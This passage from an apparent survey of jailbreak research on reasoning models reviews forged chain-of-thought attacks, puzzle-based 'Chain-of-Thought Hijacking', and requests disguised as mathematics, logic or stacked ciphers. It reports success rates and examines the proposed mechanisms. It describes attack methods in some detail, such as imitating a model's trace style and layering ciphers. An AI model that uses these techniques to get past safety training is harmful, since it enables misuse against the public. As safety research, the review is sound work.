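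An experiment with ordinary prompt injections gives better evidence that the probes can predict attacks. Ye and colleagues placed one fixed upload command inside 212 different wrappers, some of which labeled it as user text, and ran 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time when it scored highest. The score still predicted success after they controlled for the role given in the wrapper. A rise of 10 percentage points in the score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 (regression coefficient 6.01).

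The probes also help explain failures that involve no attacker. When a system prompt and a user message gave conflicting instructions, the probes' scores for the two roles predicted fairly well which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these predictions scored 0.74, compared with 0.59 for predictions based on text length.

Even so, Ye and colleagues changed the text and observed changes in both the probe and the behaviour, so style may affect each separately. To rule this out, they would have to push the activations directly towards or away from the reasoning role, as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction. They also probed only four open-weight models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the probe results can't explain why GPT-5 resisted more often than o4-mini.

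Role confusion is still the best available explanation of CoT Forgery. It explains why absurd arguments succeed and why the attack collapses when the style of the forged text changes. Both results would be hard to explain if the models were evaluating that text as a user's claim.

### How H-CoT fared on later models

Three later teams ran H-CoT themselves, each as a baseline for an attack of their own. Their results range from 5% to 100%.

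*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used 100 requests from HarmBench. Chen and colleagues used 1,883 requests from five collections. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used 50 requests from AdvBench and then the original Malicious-Educator set.

| Rerun | Requests | Success rate of H-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | HarmBench | Grok 3 Mini 66%, o4-mini 65%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60%, Claude 4 Sonnet 11% |
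| Chen and colleagues | Five collections | gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b: about 5% to 21%, depending on the collection |
| Li and colleagues | AdvBench | DeepSeek-R1 92%, Qwen3 92%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, o3-mini 86%, o1-mini 54%, GPT-5 36% |
| Li and colleagues | Malicious-Educator | DeepSeek-R1 100%, o1-mini 98%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 96%, o3-mini 90% |

For gpt-oss, the lower figures probably don't mean that developers had fixed the problem. Kuo and colleagues had not released code for adapting their prompts, so Chen and colleagues had a small model, a variant of Qwen3-8B, write the forged traces from examples. The examples have short headings and resemble o1's summaries, not gpt-oss's raw traces. They also contain remarks about staying within policy, although Kuo and colleagues had found that forged justification was counterproductive on o1.

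If style determines whether a model accepts forged reasoning, gpt-oss should reject an imitation of o1's summaries more often than an imitation of its own traces. CoT Forgery, which imitated the style of the raw traces, succeeded more than 80% of the time on the same two models. The models were therefore still vulnerable to forged reasoning, and the low success rates with o1-style summaries mostly reflect a poor forgery. The teams used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

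The success rate also depends on the choice of requests. In the rerun by Li and colleagues, H-CoT's success rate against o1-mini was 54% on AdvBench and 98% on Malicious-Educator, under the same scoring rules. Kuo and colleagues developed H-CoT on Malicious-Educator, whose requests already include a teaching pretext. Using it on another collection means adapting the requests or the forged text, which may weaken the attack. The original figures of 94% and above may therefore overstate how well H-CoT works on harmful requests in general.

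There is some evidence that newer models resist forged reasoning better, mostly from comparisons within individual studies. On AdvBench, Li and colleagues found an attack success rate of 86% for o3-mini and 36% for GPT-5. Ye and colleagues found a similar gap between o4-mini and the GPT-5 models with a different kind of forgery. However, the older o1-mini resisted H-CoT better than o3-mini did on AdvBench, so progress was not steady.

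Claude 4 Sonnet's 11% also looks like real resistance, because the same implementation reached at least 60% on the other three models. AutoRAN, an automated attack that refines its prompts using the target's replies, reached only 5% on Claude in the same tests. But Zhao and colleagues' own new attack on reasoning, which buries the request in a long puzzle, succeeded against Claude 94% of the time.

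Tests with a fixed forgery may also understate what a persistent attacker can do. Li and colleagues developed a version that searches for better forged reasoning by combining and altering pieces of text and keeping those that a judge scores as most harmful. The search raised the success rate from 54% to 92% on o1-mini and from 36% to 54% on GPT-5. In a cost test on five requests, it averaged 19 queries to the target and about 35 cents per request. Some of the gain may come from making more attempts, since a request counted as a success if any reply was harmful enough.

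Ye and colleagues expect safety training to teach models to spot CoT Forgery, as it has with older jailbreaks. They argue that this would not fix the underlying weakness, because a model that recognises familiar attacks can still fail on a new wording. And if a model learns to distrust text that sounds like reasoning but still can't tell who wrote it, it will have to distrust its own reasoning as well.

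## Does long harmless reasoning weaken a refusal?

Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, published by Zhao and colleagues in October 2025, makes the model write the distracting text itself, so the attack doesn't depend on the model accepting forged reasoning as its own. The prompt contains a demanding but harmless puzzle, such as a sudoku or a logic grid, followed by a harmful request and a cue to state the final answer. The model reasons about the puzzle, sometimes for tens of thousands of tokens, before it deals with the request. The researchers argue that the model's tendency to refuse weakens during this reasoning, an effect they call refusal dilution.

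The claim is surprising because OpenAI had reported nine months earlier that letting a model reason for longer usually makes it harder to attack.

### What the attack achieved

Zhao and colleagues first ran a pilot on s1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. The model complied with 27% of harmful requests when they cut its reasoning down to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned for its natural length, and 80% when the prompt encouraged long, step-by-step reasoning.

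The trend is steep, but the pilot did not include a puzzle. The model's extra reasoning was about the harmful request, so unrelated text cannot have obscured the request. Encouraging the model to work through the task may also have made it more willing to do it, regardless of how long it reasoned.

The main experiment used the first 100 requests in HarmBench. An auxiliary language model wrote each puzzle and combined it with the request. The software sent the combined prompt to the target model, recorded whether the target refused and how long it reasoned, and used both to revise the prompt. The table compares the results with those of AutoRAN and Mousetrap, an older attack that scrambles a request in several steps for the model to undo.

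| Target | Mousetrap | AutoRAN | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 69% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 47% | 94% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 60% | 61% | 100% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 22% | 5% | 94% |

The revised paper adds success rates of 100% on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and Seed 1.6 Thinking. The attack clearly works on models from 2025, but these success rates don't show whether the long reasoning is the cause.

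### Looking for dilution inside a model

Zhao and colleagues tested their explanation on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 40 layers. They computed a refusal direction using Arditi and colleagues' method. Removing this direction raised compliance with JailbreakBench's harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless instructions from 94% to 1%. Yamaguchi and colleagues got less consistent results with other reasoning models, so Qwen3-14B may be unusually easy to steer.

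These interventions show that the direction controls refusal, but they don't show that a puzzle weakens refusal. To test that, the researchers measured R, the component of the last token's activation along the refusal direction.

The model first used about 47,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a puzzle that came with an instruction. The researchers then deleted text from the middle of this trace to make versions as short as 1,000 tokens, and measured R at the end of each.

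For harmful instructions, R in the later layers fell as the trace grew. It also fell when the researchers wrapped the same instructions in an older jailbreak. The trend was similar but weaker in gpt-oss-20b, where they could test only traces of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

Every version of the trace ends with the same text, so the fall in R can't come from what the model had just written. That makes this a better test than comparing easy puzzles with hard ones. But a trace with its middle missing no longer makes sense as reasoning, so the model may process it differently.

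### Attention to the request

According to Zhao and colleagues, harmful words push the activations towards refusal and harmless words push them away. A longer trace adds harmless tokens that take up attention, which should weaken the push towards refusal and lower R.

A toy example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model spreads its attention evenly over all the text, which contains 50 harmful tokens and n harmless ones:

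share of attention on harmful tokens = 50 ÷ (50 + n)

With 1,000 harmless tokens, the share is 50 ÷ 1,050, or 4.8%. With 20,000, it is 50 ÷ 20,050, or 0.25%.

But the same arithmetic applies to any long text, and real models don't spread their attention evenly. They can often find one relevant sentence in a very long document. The researchers therefore measured something that the arithmetic alone can't explain:

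attention ratio = attention to harmful tokens in the prompt ÷ attention to puzzle tokens in the prompt

The harmful tokens and the puzzle tokens are both in the prompt, so neither group grows while the model reasons. If the prompt has 50 harmful tokens and 250 puzzle tokens, and attention is spread evenly across all tokens, the ratio of attention on harmful tokens to attention on puzzle tokens is 0.2 whether the reasoning trace has 1,000 tokens or 20,000.

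The same is true of uneven attention. An attention head gives each earlier token t a score s_t and converts the scores to weights:

weight of token t = exp(s_t) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of exp(s) over all the tokens so far. A longer trace makes Z larger and every weight smaller, but Z cancels in the ratio:

attention ratio = Σ exp(s) over harmful tokens ÷ Σ exp(s) over puzzle tokens

For a single head, the ratio can fall only if the attention scores shift in favour of the puzzle. In Qwen3-14B, it fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens to 0.158 with 4,000, mainly in layers 15 to 35. So within the prompt, the request received less attention relative to the puzzle, in addition to any loss from the longer text.

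This effect is much smaller than the one in the toy example. The ratio fell by about 17%, and memory limits kept the researchers from testing traces longer than 4,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the longest trace in the other experiment. The cancellation is also exact only for one head at a time. An average over many heads can shift because some lose more attention to the trace than others. Attending to the puzzle also helps a model solve it, so that attention needn't have anything to do with safety.

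To test whether the shift affects refusal, Zhao and colleagues selected 60 heads in which the ratio fell as the trace grew. Disabling selected heads weakened the refusal signal much more than disabling random ones, and made harmful and harmless requests hard to tell apart. Heads in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than those in later layers.

This is good evidence that the selected heads contribute to refusal. But the comparison with random heads used a direct harmful request and a short trace, so it doesn't show that a puzzle works by interfering with the selected ones. A more convincing experiment would restore their attention to the request during an attack and check whether the model starts refusing again.

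### Does the signal recover before the answer?

Zhao and colleagues measured R at the end of the puzzle reasoning, before the model had considered the harmful instruction in its trace, so a weak refusal signal at that point may be normal. Ri and colleagues compared traces that led to refusal with traces that led to compliance, without a puzzle attack. In all four models, the activations of the two groups differed clearly at the first token, became more alike in the middle of the trace, and diverged again towards the end.

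*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It finds that information about harmfulness stays readable in the activations throughout the trace, although its strength varies. MLPs, the components that process each token separately, push strongly towards refusal only where the answer begins. With reasoning enabled, this push was weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the trace, and didn't build up between those points.

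A model could therefore show little sign of refusing while it solves a puzzle and still refuse afterwards. Dilution can explain the jailbreak only if the refusal signal stays weak until the answer starts, and the experiment on trace length doesn't test this. Zhao and colleagues provide attention maps for the first harmful words of the answer in ten jailbreak samples. Most of the attention went to the harmless reasoning and little to the harmful request. These maps cover the relevant point in the output, but ten maps can't show whether the low attention to the request caused the model to comply.

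In a competing explanation, length matters less. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that the last layers of reasoning models favour openings such as "Okay" and suppress ones such as "Sorry" at the start of the trace. This happens even when the model later refuses, so this bias alone can't determine which attacks succeed. But it suggests that some of the resistance a chat model would show disappears as soon as reasoning begins, whether or not the prompt includes a puzzle.

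### Disguise and repeated attempts

The puzzle also disguises the request. Zhao and colleagues give an example of an attack on GPT-5 whose original goal is to stop a child labourer from talking to law enforcement. The prompt mentions neither children nor the police, and describes the situation in terms of workplace security as part of the puzzle. GPT-5 replies with a scene in which a supervisor controls a conversation between an apprentice and a compliance inspector to protect trade secrets.

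It is debatable whether this reply achieves the original goal. It is also unclear how the model failed. It may have missed the harmful meaning because the wording hid it, in which case a short puzzle with the same wording might have worked just as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the main results, but it also wrote the attacks and was one of the targets, so an independent check of the replies would be valuable.

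*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of disguise more cleanly. When a harmful request appeared word for word in the prompt, models responded safely 100% of the time with no added text, 96% with 16,000 tokens of context, and 95% with 64,000. They were less reliable when they had to piece the request together from fragments, and longer contexts widened the gap. The added text was in the prompt, not in the model's own trace, so this doesn't refute refusal dilution. But it suggests that length alone has little effect on a refusal when the harmful request is explicit.

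The success rates also reflect the search for a good prompt. For example, if each version of a prompt had a 20% chance of working, ten independent versions would succeed at least once on 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, of requests. Refining prompts with feedback can't be the whole explanation, because AutoRAN also does this and did far worse on every target. Still, the 94% on Claude is the share of requests for which a search eventually found a working prompt, and a single fixed puzzle would probably do worse. Running the same search with puzzles that need little reasoning would show how much the length of the reasoning contributes.

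Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing this when they varied GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort while using the attack on 50 requests. The attack succeeded on 36 requests (72%) at minimal effort, 38 (76%) at low effort and 34 (68%) at high effort, and chance could easily produce differences this small. If long reasoning were the main cause, success should have been clearly higher at high effort. However, the researchers note that the effort setting may not directly control the length of the trace. The model might also need a fair amount of reasoning to solve a hard puzzle at any setting.

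### Evidence that more reasoning helps

OpenAI's study, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), reached a much more favourable conclusion about long reasoning. The researchers attacked o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much computation the models spent on reasoning. They gave the models no special training against the attacks.

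Many of the tasks had a clear right answer, such as solving arithmetic problems while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct result, or multiply the result by 7. At any given attack strength, the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned more. When the researchers planted instructions in a web page the model was reading, more reasoning again brought the attack's success rate to zero in most settings.

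They also tested 35 known jailbreaks on 60 questions that broke OpenAI's content policies, and scored each model on the worst tenth of its responses to each question. The scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning. Forty people then tried to jailbreak o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort without knowing which level they faced, and the researchers tried the successful prompts at the other levels.

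| Effort level | Success of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest effort level roughly doubled the work needed for a successful attack, which helps but wouldn't stop a patient attacker. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 99% of the time at the lowest effort level and about 90% of the time at the highest.

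In one experiment, more reasoning gave almost no benefit. An automated attacker received a harmful goal and had up to 25 attempts to get relevant information from the model, using any wording. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the scoring. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from the question, so a helpful reply no longer broke OpenAI's policies, but the StrongREJECT evaluator still compared the reply with the original goal and counted it as a successful attack.

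This explanation is plausible and may also apply to some of the successes of Chain-of-Thought Hijacking. The setting is also the closest to that attack, since both involve misuse requests, free rewording and feedback from the target. OpenAI's results therefore conflict with Zhao and colleagues' results less than the headlines suggest.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, also found that 12 open-weight models ignored more planted instructions when given larger reasoning budgets, but refused plain harmful requests about as often. They set budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens by ending the trace early or prompting the model to continue. As the budget grew, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to their prompts, which explicitly told the models to ignore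 such instructions. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of plain harmful requests at every budget.

### How both findings can hold

The effect of extra reasoning depends partly on what a model has learned to do with it. When Ri and colleagues switched reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more, while gpt-oss-20b, which was trained in safety rules, tended to refuse more. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* likewise finds that higher reasoning effort made the larger gpt-oss-120b safer at every context length tested.

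*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in three sizes of DeepSeek-R1. The attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell as the reasoning was shortened from 1,024 tokens to fewer than ten, and was lowest with reasoning switched off. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests, the rate stayed high until almost no reasoning was left. These results agree with the s1-32B pilot but are harder to reconcile with the flat results of Wu and colleagues, whose smallest reasoning budget was 100 tokens.

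*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning generally adds the most robustness when a model is already robust and the attack resembles the model's training data. That would explain why o1 and gpt-oss benefit while less carefully trained models don't. It also suggests that an attack disguised in an unfamiliar way could cancel the benefit even in a well-trained model.

The effect also depends on what the model reasons about. Raising the reasoning effort gives the model more room to examine a suspicious request, whereas adding a puzzle gives it something else to work on. *RAPO* (2026) measured the share of the reasoning trace that dealt with safety and found that it was larger in refusals than in successful jailbreaks, and that it fell as the attacks became more complex. This is only a correlation, since a model that has decided to refuse will naturally write about safety,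 but it suggests that total length is the wrong thing to measure.

Zaremba and colleagues had already seen signs of this problem. At every effort level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of attempts with the most reasoning than on attempts with a typical amount. They call this "nerd sniping" and say the model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops. Their automated attacker also sometimes produced a "distraction attack", which made the model spend its reasoning on something unrelated to the policy. More reasoning can therefore help on average and still accompany failures in particular cases.

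A "think less" attack, which got the model to cut its reasoning short, also raised success rates, considerably on o1-mini and less on o1-preview. This would not be expected if reasoning always weakened refusals. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a long harmless task can draw a model away from its safety reasoning, especially when the task also hides what the attacker wants. It is still unknown how much the length adds to the effect of the disguise.

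### Tests on newer models

No independent team seems to have repeated Chain-of-Thought Hijacking on the leading models of 2026. *Unreal Thinking* (2026), a paper about hidden triggers planted in models, includes an attack called CoT Hijacking among its comparisons. The attack scores at most 0.47 on AdvBench and 0.31 on StrongREJECT. The paper uses small open-weight models such as Qwen2.5-7B, so these scores are weak evidence of how the attack would perform on large commercial ones.

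*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested other attacks on recent Claude models. Fixed disguises succeeded in 0.17% of roughly 50,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies worked best on both. If the same is true of puzzles, a puzzle copied from the 2025 paper would probably fail, but a search for puzzles that work on the new model might succeed. The study's percentages are per attempt, so they aren't comparable with the 94% to 100% that Zhao and colleagues reported, which are per request.

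The closest test of dilution uses tools instead of puzzles. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models harmful requests, each paired with an image. The models answered either directly or with access to tools for tasks such as zooming in or reading text. All 11 refused less often with tools. The share of requests they failed to refuse rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 27.1% to 31.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4.

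The researchers suspect that tool results bury the original request, an effect they call context dilution. Among requests that a model had refused when it had no tools, failures to refuse were close to zero when it made no tool calls and became more common with each additional call. But a model that is going to refuse has little use for a tool, so a tendency to comply with certain requests could explain both the calls and the failures.

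Takehi and colleagues also repeated the original request and image just before the final answer, which reduced the failure rate by 7.6% on average. This is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the context themselves, but the repetition may have worked by prompting the model to reconsider. In another experiment, they replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the whole original image. The models failed to refuse about 34% of the time with either tool. Showing the image again should have lowered that rate if the main problem were that the image was too far back in the context.

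## Do harmful requests get through when posed as mathematics, logic or planning problems?

Chain-of-Thought Hijacking puts a puzzle in front of a harmful request. Another family of attacks writes the request itself as a puzzle, which the model must partly solve to identify what the user wants.

These attacks can work because developers teach models to refuse mostly with examples in ordinary language, while models learn to solve problems from much more varied material, including proofs, program code and encoded text. A model may therefore understand a harmful request written in a form it never learned to refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt called this mismatched generalisation in 2023.

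As a harmless example, take the sentence "every child who finishes lunch gets a biscuit". In first-order logic, a formal language for statements about things and their properties, it becomes:

∀x [(Child(x) ∧ FinishesLunch(x)) → GetsBiscuit(x)]

This reads "for every x, if x is a child and x finishes lunch, then x gets a biscuit". The meaning is unchanged, but the sentence now looks like a logic exercise. A model told to prove something from this line and illustrate the proof will probably describe children eating lunch, although nobody asked for that directly.

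The attacker needs the model to decode the request, comply with it, and still give a useful answer:

p(useful harmful answer) = p(decodes) × p(complies | decodes) × p(useful | decodes and complies)

A harder disguise tends to lower the first and last factors. The attacker hopes that it raises the middle one by more.

### Requests rewritten as mathematics

*Jailbreaking Large Language Models with Symbolic Mathematics* (Bethany, Nolazco Flores and colleagues, 2024) introduced MathPrompt, an attack that used GPT-4o to rewrite 120 harmful questions as problems in set theory, abstract algebra and logic. The target model had to solve each problem and illustrate the solution with a realistic example, which contained the harmful content. The attack succeeded 73.6% of the time on average across 13 models, compared with about 1% for the plain questions.

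The 13 models include two Gemini models counted twice, with different safety settings, so only 11 are distinct. All of them answered without extended reasoning, so the result shows that the gap existed before reasoning models became common. Bethany and colleagues also found that a small, separate language model represented the original and rewritten questions very differently, but this doesn't show how the target models represented them.

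MathPrompt changes both the notation and the content of a request. To find out which change matters, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) compared two kinds of encoding in *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*. In the first, GPT-4.1 mini turned each request into a genuine problem in set theory, formal logic or quantum mechanics. In the second, a simple program added mathematical notation but left the original words in place. It presented pieces of the request as the terms of a sum or as a conditional probability, or scattered symbols through the text.

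The rewritten problems succeeded 46% of the time on HarmBench requests and 56% on JailbreakBench requests, averaged over eight models. The researchers tested the notation-only versions on just four of these: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B. Averaging the published results for these four gives a fairer comparison:

| Requests | Rewritten as a problem | Notation only | Plain request |
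|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (159) | 56% | 11% | 8% |
| JailbreakBench (100) | 64% | 9% | 6% |

Mathematical notation alone had almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attacks succeed because the requests are rewritten, but they acknowledge that the two kinds of prompt also differ in length, complexity and format. The instructions differed too, with the rewritten prompts asking for a solution with a real-world example and the notation-only prompts asking the model to decode the message and respond. Nobody tested an equally thorough rewrite in plain English, so it's unclear whether notation makes a rewritten request any more effective.

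The rewriting can also leave the topic of a harmful request visible. One published example starts from a request for an article blaming the Korean War entirely on South Korea. The formal-logic version still defines its symbols in plain English, and those definitions mention South Korea starting the war, so a model could identify the topic without solving anything. This version no longer contains the direct instruction to write propaganda, which suggests that some refusals depend on a request being phrased as a direct instruction.

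Harmful requests posed as set theory and formal logic succeeded about equally often, and those posed as quantum mechanics succeeded less often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the readable labels in the quantum version revealed the harmful intent, but the logic example also has readable labels. The quantum problems may simply have been harder to follow. Vicuna-13B, an older model with weak mathematical skills, gave harmful answers to 21% of them on HarmBench, compared with 45% for set theory.

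GPT-5 resisted better than most of the other models. The three rewrites succeeded on 13% to 32% of HarmBench requests and 25% to 52% of JailbreakBench requests. Some of this resistance came from a filter that blocks certain prompts about biological and other weapons before they reach the model. Gemini 3 Flash is also a recent model, but the rewrites succeeded against it at rates between 58% and 70%. GPT-5 nano judged all the answers, and no human checked its judgments.

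In *Logic Jailbreak*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a related attack on two similar models, DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first. They translated 100 requests into first-order logic and tried them on both. With GPT-4 as the judge, the first attempt succeeded on 54% of requests to V3 and 45% of requests to R1. Within five attempts, the rates were 75% and 70%. The reasoning trace didn't stop the attack, and with only 100 requests, the differences are too small to show that it made R1 more resistant.

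### Scrambled requests

*A Mousetrap* (Yao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that hides the wording of a harmful request. The attack applies several exactly reversible transformations in turn, such as replacing letters or changing the order of words. It then tells the model how to undo them and sets the task in a role-play about a villain.

Before adding the role-play, the researchers tested longer chains of transformations on o1-mini, using requests that a single transformation rarely got through. With three transformations, an average of 6.3 out of ten attempts per request succeeded. The average fell with four and five because o1-mini made more mistakes reconstructing the request.

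The full Mousetrap attack, with up to three transformations, succeeded on 96% of 50 requests to o1-mini and 86% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, it succeeded on 98% with a permissive content filter and 70% with a stricter one. A request counted as a success only if all three attempts with the same number of transformations worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes no separate reasoning trace, so the attack doesn't depend on one. Mousetrap did much worse on the newer models in Zhao and colleagues' comparison.

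It isn't clear how much of the original success came from deceiving the model. When Yao and colleagues put unscrambled requests into the same template, OpenAI's service rejected every one with an error message about its usage policy, which suggests that a separate filter caught them. Scrambling may therefore have helped partly by getting requests past that filter. The attack also worked less well when the model had to write out its reconstruction, perhaps because the decoded request was then easier for the filter or the model to detect.

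Other attacks teach the model a cipher that it can't have memorised. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) swapped pairs of letters and used harmless questions and answers to show models how to converse in the resulting cipher. With e and z swapped, and t and q swapped, "what is the capital of France" becomes "whaq is qhz capiqal of francz". The alphabet has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible rearrangements, so a developer can't train a filter on every disguised version of a harmful request.

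Claude Sonnet 4 gave harmful answers in all five attempts once seven pairs were swapped, and Gemini 3 Flash did so with ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in four out of five, but its answers had little detail and often broke off. GPT-5.5 complied only once in five attempts, but it complied every time when Rivasseau combined the cipher with an older jailbreak that builds up over several messages, although only on one task.

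Five attempts are very few, since an attack that works 60% of the time has about an 8% chance of succeeding five times in a row. More importantly, Rivasseau switched off the models' reasoning. With reasoning on, the models translated the request into English and their safety training still worked. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its programming interface returned an error if a developer tried to disable reasoning, which rules out this version of the attack.

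Rivasseau presents the attack as new, but Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, had already taught models random codes within the prompt. They tried up to 20 codes for each HarmBench request and succeeded on 86.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People checked the answers that a model had marked as harmful. They could adjust a code's difficulty by changing how many letters it replaced. Smaller models refused when the code was easy and wrote nonsense when it was very hard, so the attack worked best on them with codes of intermediate difficulty.

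### Decoding a request and noticing the harm

A model that refuses an encoded request may have recognised the harm, while one that produces nonsense has failed to decode the request. *Three Minds, One Legend* (Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful study on this point because it measured decoding and attack success separately.

They first encoded 1,583 harmful requests with one cipher at a time and sent them to o4-mini. For eight of the nine ciphers, the model decoded at least 97% of the requests, but the attack succeeded on only 16% to 27%. With letters replaced by numerical character codes, o4-mini decoded every request but gave harmful answers to only 19%. This fits OpenAI's example of o1 decoding a simple cipher and then refusing.

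Stacking ciphers changed the results, as the next table shows for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 125 requests. The last column divides the success rate by the decoding rate, assuming that an attack can succeed only if the model decodes the request.

| Ciphers stacked | Requests decoded | Attack success | Success among decoded requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1.6% | 2% |
| 2 | 99% | 53.6% | 54% |
| 3 | 92% | 65.6% | 72% |

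Adding a second cipher barely changed p(decodes), but p(complies | decodes) rose steeply, taking the success rate from under 2% to over half. The one-cipher rate is low partly because Nguyen and colleagues chose requests that o4-mini had refused under every cipher used alone. The prompts also included a story about a novelist and instructions for decoding, but these were present at every level, so they can't explain the increase on their own.

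The researchers repeated the test with Claude's reasoning switched off. Reasoning lowered the attack's success rate with one cipher and raised it with two or more. The success rate peaked at three ciphers with reasoning and at two without it. This helps reconcile the study with Rivasseau's observation that reasoning protects models, since Rivasseau used only one cipher, a letter substitution.

Nguyen and colleagues also developed a search that learns from failed attempts and stacks up to six ciphers. It succeeded on 80.8% of requests to o4-mini, 85.6% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 100% to DeepSeek-R1. People reviewed the answers the automated judge marked as unsafe, so these figures probably contain fewer false successes than most. Prompts that worked on Claude succeeded on o4-mini only 34% of the time, which suggests the search has to find the right difficulty for each model.

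Mismatched generalisation only partly explains these results. It accounts well for a model that answers in code without writing the request in English. It doesn't explain as well why a model would comply after decoding the request into plain English, the form that safety training covers best. Huang and colleagues instead propose computational overload, in which the model has to translate, compose an answer and check for harm all at once, so a difficult translation leaves less capacity for the check.

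Decoding a request may leave a model too little capacity to check it for harm. In support of this, models' scores on a general knowledge test fell steadily as the codes became harder. That shows harder codes reduce performance in general, but not that they affect the safety check in particular. The model might also treat the decoded text as the solution to an exercise rather than as a request. Asking the model to assess the decoded text for harm before it answers would help to separate these explanations. If it labels the text harmful and then answers anyway, lack of capacity for the check is unlikely to be the whole problem.

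Stronger reasoning can raise or lower an attack's success rate, depending on how hard the disguise is for the model. A more capable model can see through a simple disguise and refuse the request, but it can also follow a complicated one that a weaker model would answer with nonsense. Rivasseau's cipher failed against Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 because they couldn't do the task and produced only gibberish or vague fragments.

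Huang and colleagues argue that more capable models are more vulnerable, but their main results are mixed. The attack worked on 59.1% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o and 64.1% to the smaller GPT-4o mini, even though it made slightly more attempts per request on GPT-4o. Newer models also seem to be better at detecting harm. Fixed disguises almost never worked in the red-team study of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and GPT-5 was among the models most resistant to mathematical rewrites. It is still unclear whether layered ciphers tailored to these models would work better.

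### Planning problems

An attacker could also present a harmful request as a planning or scheduling problem, in which the model has to arrange actions under constraints. No published study seems to have tested such problems as a jailbreak, although MathPrompt does something similar by representing the steps of a procedure as mathematical operations.

The nearest evidence comes from robotics, where the requests are undisguised but the resulting plans can be dangerous. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) compares 23 models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to find a workable plan in only 0.4% of tasks, but 28.7% of its plans were dangerous. Among the five best planners, the share of workable plans that were also safe ranged from 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 81% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning effort. Skill at planning evidently doesn't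 guarantee safe plans. But overlooking a hazard in a household task is a different failure from helping someone commit a crime, so these figures don't measure how often posing a harmful request as a planning problem would work.

### What the attacker gets back

An encoded request can avoid a refusal and still produce a worthless answer. Peng and colleagues included a simple letter-shifting cipher among their comparisons. When they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, the cipher scored 100% on three models. When GPT-4 judged the content instead, the scores were 2%, 29% and 31%. Most of the answers first counted as successes had no meaningful content.

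Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave a name to the accuracy that a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak, and measured losses of up to 92% in mathematics. They didn't test ciphers or MathPrompt. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, did cover ciphers, which made up 19 of their 28 jailbreaks. At Anthropic, they applied the jailbreaks to multiple-choice science questions with known answers and calculated:

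relative loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

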